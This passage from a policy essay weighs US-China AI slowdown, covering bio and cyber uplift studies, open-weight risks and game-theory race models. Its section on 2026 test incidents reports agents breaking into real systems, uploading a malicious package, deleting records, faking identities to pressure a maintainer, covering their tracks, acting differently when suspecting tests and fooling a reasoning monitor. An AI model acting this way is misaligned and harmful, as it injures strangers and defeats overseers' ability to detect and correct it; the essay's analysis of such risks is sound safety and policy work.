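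Each country could try to gain that time on its own, through rules on dismissals or a tax on automation, until it lost too much business. If companies threatened to move to whichever country taxed automation least, the two governments would have a reason to negotiate. But an agreed minimum tax would deal with that threat, and it would not have to slow the development of frontier AI.

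## Whether AI-enabled terrorism and rogue AI agents threaten every state

Terrorism and rogue AI agents can threaten a country from abroad, where its laws don't apply, so they could be better reasons than unemployment for the United States and China to slow down together. That depends on whether AI makes these dangers much worse, whether they threaten both countries, and whether slower development would reduce them.

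### Beginners in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models. But an amateur with a chatbot still has to handle real cells and equipment.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI would help with that. In the summer of 2025, they let 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Nobody taught them any biology. Their tasks used a harmless stand-in to model the work of making a virus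 from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The margin of error runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

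One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work takes practical skill that nobody can learn from text. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they went through the participants' chats for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so if bad advice held people back in 2025, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also for SecureBio, add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

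AI helps much more with biology done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Experts with only the internet had attempted four of those sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

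Planning an attack falls somewhere between the two. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little or no relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, each meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used AI and others a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had been used. AI-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings as high as an expert's instructions would, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. This is some of the clearest evidence of AI helping would-be attackers, but it concerns a weapon that is unlikely to harm the United States and China at once, because radioactive material contaminates one place rather than spreading from country to country as a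 contagious disease can.

People with some training may gain more from AI than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Hong and colleagues looked for this effect in only one task and saw no clear sign of it, but few of their participants knew much biology. Anthropic judges that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These are a company's judgments about its own products, and MCNAIR's review of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 notes that some of the key tests may have involved fewer than ten experts.

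In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future version of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The 2025 models almost certainly raised novices' success by less than that. As of late 2026, AI probably gives real help to someone with a little biological training, but the evidence that it can turn a complete amateur into a bioterrorist is still weak.

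### Hackers and defenders

Controlled studies of amateur hackers matter less than they used to, because the newest models can carry out much of an attack by themselves. During a 2026 test described below, Mythos 5 got into a real security company's database without human help. A terrorist with a similar model and no safeguards might need to do little more than choose a target.

However, a model that succeeds against a practice network may not be able to defeat a well-run bank or power company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested an earlier Anthropic model on networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the model might therefore fail against well-defended systems.

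Defenders can also use AI, and they may gain more from it than attackers. A software company can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. AI developers can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic allows only vetted people and organisations to use Mythos 5.1 directly, but builds its abilities into a security product for business customers. A head start helps less if a hospital or water company takes a year to update its computers. It also helps less in biology, where a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software repair.

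A joint slowdown could give defenders a longer head start. Suppose developers first give a new model only to defenders, and a rival releases an equally capable one to everyone six months later. If both countries developed AI at half the speed, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, and defenders would have twice as long to make repairs. But if only the United States slowed down, Chinese developers would catch up sooner, and American defenders would lose some of the time they have now.

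### Models that anyone can download

Whether defenders get a head start depends on who can obtain a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

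A company that publishes a model's weights gives up those powers. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask. Users can also train away its safeguards cheaply, as Abiri pointed out in criticising careless racing. If the model later turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, no company or government can recall every copy. Neither the United States nor China can pass a law that stops a terrorist from using the other's model once it is on thousands of hard drives.

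Developers can try to make a model safe before they publish it by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well in protein-design models, but that further training by a user (fine-tuning) might undo it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents built on general-purpose models can increasingly operate specialised biological design tools for people who lack the skill, and let experts test far more designs. AISI has also begun to test whether a downloadable agent can rebuild such tools from a published paper, which would make restricting access to them less effective.

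The American company Reflection ran a small trial before releasing its open model, Beam, in which novices had to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial compared Beam's help with that of Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot, to estimate Beam's marginal risk, meaning how much danger it would add to what was already available. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, and it was only one input to Reflection's decision to release Beam.

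A single company can reasonably judge a model by its marginal risk, since withholding the model protects nobody if terrorists can download an equally dangerous one. But if every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one already available, the danger can grow through a series of releases that each seem harmless. If each new model were 10% more useful to terrorists than the last, the newest model after five releases would be 61% more useful than the original. Neither country can stop this by itself, because its companies would still be competing with open models from the other. Terrorism therefore gives Washington and Beijing a good reason to agree on limits on releasing model weights.

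### How equally terrorism threatens the two countries

An attack with a contagious disease would threaten both the United States and China wherever it took place. A radiological attack would hurt mainly the country where it happened, and so might a cyberattack if the hackers chose their targets carefully. The two governments don't have all the same enemies, so either could hope that terrorists would attack only its rival. China's close surveillance may also make domestic plots harder to organise, though it would do little to stop an epidemic that began abroad. Bioterrorism is therefore the kind of terrorism most likely to give both states a reason for restraint. Security services as well as researchers are now concerned about the danger. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency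 warned about it in October.

General limits on AI development would be a blunt way to reduce this threat, because they would not affect models that people have already downloaded and would delay a great deal of harmless AI. A policy analysis covered in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) recommends nine layers of defence. It argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments must deter a state weapons programme. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders, for instance, and AI developers can block dangerous questions or decline to publish a model's weights. Such measures could start sooner than a slowdown and cost far less.

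Still, AI safeguards don't block everything, as Zhang's participants found, and they offer no protection if thieves obtain a model's weights. Developers also can't filter out a dangerous ability they haven't anticipated. A slowdown would give them more time to discover such abilities before publishing a model. That makes a slowdown a useful addition to release limits for preventing terrorism, but not a good substitute for them.

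### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, several American companies disclosed that their AI agents had entered other people's computers during tests. The first was OpenAI, which announced on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos says in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that OpenAI's agent reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

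Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents. In each, a model was attempting a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that there was no internet connection, but somebody had set up the environment wrongly, and there was one. Anthropic describes the incidents as follows:

- Mythos 5 opened an account at PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
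- Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon the exercise and couldn't.

AISI's test in July 2026 went wrong differently, because the institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It wanted to see what they could do with a human attacker's resources, so it had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

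In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also tried to persuade people to run malicious files and left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

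A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the security alert and found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The incidents at Anthropic exposed strangers' data and caused a company to lose records, but this damage was minor compared with what criminal hackers do every week.

These cases leave little doubt that an AI agent can cause trouble across borders. A British agency ran an American model, which attacked people who had no connection to either. Programmers in China and the United States depend on much of the same public software, so a malicious package could hurt both. If an agent from an American laboratory accidentally broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, China might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. The two countries seem about equally exposed, even though most of the known incidents began with American models.

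### Faulty tests or faulty models

McKerchar thinks the incidents were mainly containment failures that long-established security practices would have prevented. This is largely true, because the agents would have had nobody real to attack if the testers had cut the internet connection. AISI adds that some of its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe the task could not be done the intended way, and that nobody had told it not to deceive people.

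Poor containment explains how the models reached strangers' computers, but not why they attacked them. In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently treated the targets as part of a simulation. By September, it instead blamed "biased reasoning", meaning that the models dismissed evidence that the internet was real, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

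AISI reached a similar conclusion by replaying its worst case in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on. They added up to 16 pieces of information showing or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs. Yet when they only asked it about the plan, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds.

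They then put eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges to measure how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
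| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low figures may understate the risk. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into obstacles that a more capable model might overcome. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they may have behaved well because they suspected that someone was testing their behaviour. They raised that suspicion far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra may instead overstate the risk. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might be more careful with real targets.

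Results also vary widely with the design of the test. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but scored 1% or less in AISI's challenges. Across the tests, Mythos 5 is unusually reckless and its successors are better, but none of these percentages measures the chance of an attack in ordinary use.

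All eight models in AISI's comparison are American, so it gives no rates for Chinese ones, but there is at least one comparable Chinese case. Engineers working with Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had opened a connection from the company's servers to an outside computer and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency, without being asked to do either. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for finishing tasks during training encourages this kind of behaviour. Chinese companies also train agents to finish long tasks, so their models probably have similar faults, but one case isn't enough to tell whether those faults are more or less common than in American models.

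### From incidents to loss of control

The incidents fall far short of a loss of control. AISI's agents hardly count as rogue, because their operators could easily stop them. To cause a lasting loss of control, an AI system would need somewhere to keep running after its operators shut it down, and the ability to defeat everyone who tried to remove it.

The best evidence against drawing a larger conclusion is that the agents pursued narrow goals. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued any goal beyond completing the exercise, and in its four incidents they never tried to hide what they had done or to work with other agents. In AISI's test, no agent tried to attack the institute's own systems or to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off part of the computer system where it was running. The agents also ran without the safeguards that companies put on their public products. Anthropic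 says the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth.

Narrow aims are only partly reassuring, because even an agent whose only goal is to finish its task has a reason to avoid interference until the task is done. In AISI's worst case, the agent covered its tracks and considered taking on a new identity so that it could continue, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. An agent that behaved this way with a longer task and much greater ability could be very hard to stop.

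The incidents are more worrying as evidence of weaknesses in the methods developers would rely on to notice a far more dangerous system. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness, it missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 had made such a persuasive case that its targets were simulated. If newer models can usually tell when they are being tested, developers can't be sure that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use.

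Anthropic has since introduced live monitors that reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, and it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduces biased reasoning. People who expect AI to improve gradually can reasonably hope that developers will keep finding faults like these while they are still minor. People who expect an intelligence explosion have less reason for hope, since AI might become far more capable between one round of repairs and the next. Rendall and colleagues add that AI systems able to copy themselves could come to outnumber people, but they also cite sceptics who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. The incidents of 2026 can't settle that disagreement, but they show that a capable model can have a serious fault its developer has not noticed, which makes loss of control somewhat more plausible than before.

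If people permanently lost control of a very powerful AI, both countries would suffer, whichever had built it. This danger is more evenly shared than any other in the case for slowing down.

A slowdown would do little to prevent more incidents like those of 2026, which happened during tests. Developers can avoid most such incidents without a treaty by disconnecting their tests from the internet and watching them as they run. Longer testing before release, the mildest form of slowdown, could even lead to more incidents.

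Slower development would do more to prevent loss of control, provided researchers used the time to learn why models behave this way and how to detect it. Anthropic draws this conclusion from its own incidents and supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". It has a commercial interest in coordination, since a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors. Regardless of that interest, if developers can't yet tell a safe model from one that behaves well only in tests, each government has reason to want the other's laboratories to slow down as well as its own.

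## Whether restraint serves each state's own interest: the game-theory models

Suppose China stopped developing the most advanced AI and the United States could be sure of it. A purely self-interested American government would then either stop too or carry on alone. If carrying on would serve its interests better, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a central tenet of the case for racing. If stopping would, the contest is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue. Researchers who have modeled this choice formally have reached opposite answers, mostly because they started from different assumptions.

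### How likely disaster has to be

The simplest model needs only three numbers: the value of winning (*W*), the harm from a disaster (*D*) and the probability that building superintelligence causes one (*p*). If neither country builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. A country that builds it while its rival holds back can expect:

average payoff from racing alone = (1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *D*

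Holding back is better when this is below 0, which happens once *p* exceeds a critical level:

critical risk = *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

The contest changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the risk of disaster rises above a critical level. That level is 10% if a disaster would be 9 times as bad as winning would be good, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. The contest is still a dilemma above that level because each country does better by racing if its rival races. Holding back would then leave the danger in place and let the rival win.

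The formula leaves out the harm from losing, because a country can't lose to a rival that is holding back. So the harm from Chinese dominance, however great, doesn't by itself make the contest a prisoner's dilemma. But the greater that harm, the more confident the United States must be that China will hold back before it does better by holding back too. Suppose that the risk of disaster is 20%, that a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and that each country has an even chance of winning if both race. The United States then does better by holding back if it puts the chance of Chinese restraint above 44% when losing is as bad as winning is good, or above 62% when losing is three times as bad.

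When the risk is just above the critical level, restraint is possible but fragile. If the risk were 11% instead of 20%, and losing would be as bad as winning would be good, the United States would have to be 90% sure that China would hold back too for restraint to serve its own interest.

The model also assumes that the risk is the same whether one country builds superintelligence or both race to build it. Yet advocates of slowing down together argue that competition makes developers careless. A country whose rival had stopped could take its time, and might cut the risk from 20% to 3%. If the critical risk were 10%, that country would be tempted to carry on alone, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. The outcome therefore depends on the risk of building superintelligence alone and carefully, which is probably lower than the risk of a race.

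At very low risks, the two countries may not want a joint slowdown. If losing is half as bad as winning is good, and a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, both prefer racing to joint restraint when the risk is below about 2.7%. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure in each round, where two unsafe players earn 2 points each and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole game, players average 59 points each if both are always safe, and 68 times their chance of avoiding ruin if both are always unsafe. Being unsafe together therefore scores higher until the chance of ruin passes about 13%.

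### Four possible outcomes

Roussel and colleagues add luck and unequal capability. In their model, two states are trying to develop superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. Five quantities determine the result:

- The safety level, *s*, is the chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.
- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
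- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters.
- The winner's advantage, *A*, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the loser gets nothing.
- The disaster cost, *C*, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.

The 15% risk from racing is a judgment based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

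If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 in capability, the amount of safety it gives up. Each state's expected payoff is:

chance of winning × [own safety − (1 − own safety) × *C*] + chance of losing × [rival's safety × (1 − *A*) − (1 − rival's safety) × *C*]

Comparing the payoffs from pausing and racing shows how costly a disaster must be before a state prefers to pause. Write *B* for (1 − *s*) ÷ σ, and *R* for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The state pauses in these cases:

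- if the rival pauses: *C* ≥ [*A* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *R* − 1
- if the rival races: *C* ≥ [*sA* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *R* − 1

Take two equally capable states, with uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1. The first formula gives 1.6 and the second 8.9. If a disaster costs less than 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, and they call this Safe Harmony. In between is a trust dilemma. With a disaster cost of 3, for example, the payoffs are as follows, with the American number first:

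| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **US races** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

Racing while China pauses would raise the American chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but the added risk of disaster outweighs that gain. With these payoffs, the United States does better by pausing if it thinks China is more than 48% likely to pause.

A "pause" in this model still ends with one state safely building superintelligence. When both states pause, each gets a payoff of 0.50 because each has an even chance of dominating the other. This resembles a very careful race more than a moratorium, under which nobody would build superintelligence.

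A real moratorium would preserve the present balance, so its appeal depends on how much each state values that balance. Suppose a state could be certain of winning if it broke the moratorium, again with a 15% risk of disaster. If it valued the present balance at 0.8, it would keep to the moratorium as long as it put the harm from a disaster at 0.33 or more. If it valued the balance at only 0.3, the harm would have to be at least 3.7. A moratorium should therefore appeal more to the country that is ahead than to one that expects to rise.

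The choice of scale also makes restraint look easier in Roussel and colleagues' model than in the simplest one. With a 15% risk, restraint requires a disaster to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good in the simplest model, but only 1.6 times in theirs. The simplest model counts the present balance as 0, while theirs counts losing as 0. Measured from the 0.50 that each state gets when both pause, a disaster cost of 1.6 is about 4.2 times as bad as winning is good. The rest of the difference arises because a lone racer always wins in the simplest model but sometimes loses in theirs.

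### When one country is ahead

A gap in capability changes the results a great deal, and not always in the same direction. The formulas above give these ranges for the disaster cost:

| Assumptions | Both race | Trust dilemma | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| No gap, winner's advantage 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
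| No gap, uncertainty 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| Gap of 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| Gap of 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.2 and a disaster cost of 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. The leader will probably win anyway, so it has little to gain by taking risks. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still does better by pausing, because that cuts the risk of disaster from 15% to under 6%.

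A small gap between the leader and the laggard can make restraint harder or easier, depending on the disaster cost. At a disaster cost of 2, two states that trust each other can both pause if there is no gap, but they both race if the gap is 0.1. The laggard is too far behind to be content with a fair contest, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore the laggard. At a disaster cost of 5, the same gap makes restraint easier. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, so the laggard does better by pausing too, and neither needs to trust the other.

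The size of these gaps in months depends on how much time a racing country gains on a pausing one. If China could gain eight months, a gap of 0.1 would be a lead of about five months and a gap of 0.2 a lead of about 11. The actual American lead of four to nine months falls mostly between the two, so we can't tell from the model whether Washington could pause first without losing too much.

The laggard might hold back if it had less to lose from coming second. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the Subversion example, sharing enough to cut the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.65 would make the laggard pause. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

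Roussel and colleagues also conclude that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible favours a pause. But somebody always wins in their model, so σ measures the role of luck in the race, not the chance that the whole effort fails. The thresholds fall when σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 because a state gains little by cutting corners if luck largely decides who wins.

### Why an earlier model was so pessimistic

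Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0 to 1, if another team wins safely.

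When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses this level of safety:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If the leader were any safer, the second team could gain by taking more risk and overtaking it. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Two equal teams take no precautions.

This is far bleaker than the result for the same gap in the model of Roussel and colleagues, mainly because Armstrong and colleagues never treat a disaster as worse than the worst possible defeat. In their model, a team at full enmity regards its rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster, while a team at lower enmity regards that victory as better. In the terms Roussel and colleagues use, this amounts to a disaster cost of 0, at which two equal states race in either model. A government should reject that assumption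 if it thinks extinction much worse than Chinese dominance, but should take the older model seriously if it thinks them equally bad.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more could be dangerous. When the largest possible difference in skill equals what a team can gain by dropping every precaution, their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
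|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every scenario compared, while more competitors generally make it more dangerous. Under full enmity and no information, increasing the number of teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best performer always wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to raise a state's chance of winning. If two states learn that their capabilities are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, they may abandon safety to get ahead. The second effect is stronger in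 a very decisive race, so it is safer if each state knows only its own capability, whereas in a less decisive race it is safer if they also know each other's.

They illustrate this with the early nuclear and missile races. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew whether extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 how to build a bomb was much clearer, and the American government spent heavily and worked in secret. Not knowing a rival's strength can also be dangerous. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles, it had already built 40. By 1965 it had more than 1,000.

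These results are not an argument against inspections, because the information in both models is about how capable a rival is, and neither model includes agreements between states. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that when agreements are possible, information about whether a rival is keeping its promises can help states cooperate.

In a version of the model where the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, both states take less care than when only the winner's can, because each state's own precautions do less to protect it. A harm that either country could cause may therefore be a better reason for a joint agreement than for restraint by one country alone.

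### Whether one country can reduce the danger alone

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries, exactly one of which will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace, and the winner gets more than the loser. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss that represents the added risk of catastrophe.

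Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing 20. Each country has an even chance if both choose the same pace, but only a 20% chance if it keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points:

gain from accelerating alone = (0.5 − 0.2) × (100 − 20) = 24

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 24 and a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is above 24. With a shared cost of 40, each country expects to do better at the baseline pace if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely (24 ÷ 40) to show restraint.

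In this model, no shared harm is great enough to make a state hold back while its rival accelerates, because the state would suffer the harm anyway and might as well improve its chance of winning. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. A state that pauses may still win, and if it does, everyone is safe. So a state that fears disaster enough will pause even if its rival races.

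Neither assumption is obviously right. If the danger is that the first superintelligence escapes control, it matters who builds it and how carefully, as Roussel and colleagues assume. But one careful country can do much less about the danger of war, or of terrorists obtaining AI that either country released in haste.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster does not deter anyone once a race is under way. A player who is ready to deploy AGI compares going first with letting the rival go first. The expected disaster is equally bad either way, so it cancels out. Suppose deploying costs 10, AGI works safely 80% of the time, and the loser gets nothing. Each player then prefers to go first if AGI is worth more than 10 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5, however bad a disaster would be.

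But if a disaster would cause a loss of 100, deploying is worthwhile in itself only if AGI is worth more than (10 + 20) ÷ 0.8, or 37.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", where both players rush to deploy AGI even though they expect it to make them worse off. A loss of 1,000 would raise the top of the region to 262.5. The players would race no harder than before, but racing would be against their own interest over a wider range of AGI values.

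Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues study the decision to start racing, while *Strategic Preemption* treats the rival's acceleration as given. The two results are therefore compatible. In a trust dilemma, too, a player who is sure the other will race does better by racing. Tan's model doesn't show that two countries would refuse to stop together, because it doesn't include that option.

Tan suggests that stopping would be easier if the loser received a share of the prize. In the example, a 40% share would eliminate the suicide region. Tan's other remedy, liability for unsafe deployment, is harder to imagine between nuclear powers because no court could make either government pay.

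### Races that last for years

A country in a one-off game can't respond to what its rival does, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and ordinary AI progress brings smaller rewards along the way. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. This threat can sustain restraint even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is probably a long way off and that ordinary progress brings greater rewards when both countries keep to the baseline.

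Both conditions are doubtful. The threat becomes weaker as AGI comes closer, because there may be no later round in which to carry it out. The other condition is that the two countries earn more in the meantime by going slowly together than by going fast together. AI companies plainly expect faster progress to bring in more revenue, though going slowly could still earn more if racing wastes money on duplicated work.

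*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by a second RAND researcher, finds that cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but that each country does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated play strengthens the incentive to compete, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Abraham and colleagues may have reached the opposite result partly because the players in their model can only choose how fast to develop AI. When Root's model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, Root sees a possible reason for the two countries to cooperate on keeping the technology from others.

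*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors that can continuously adjust how fast they advance and can observe each other's speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced competitor is ahead of it, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both competitors' profits. The competitors are profit-seeking companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

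Two boundaries determine what happens. Write *g* for the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development, *a* for how strongly a competitor's own progress raises its profits, and *b* for how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If the rate at which disasters strike is constant, the boundaries are:

- lower boundary = (1 − *g*) × (*a* − *b*)
- upper boundary = (1 − *g*) × *a*

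Below the lower boundary, two evenly matched competitors can't sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety research. Between the boundaries, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in a trust dilemma. Above the upper boundary, pacing is stable but all-out racing isn't. When *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of that maximum, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

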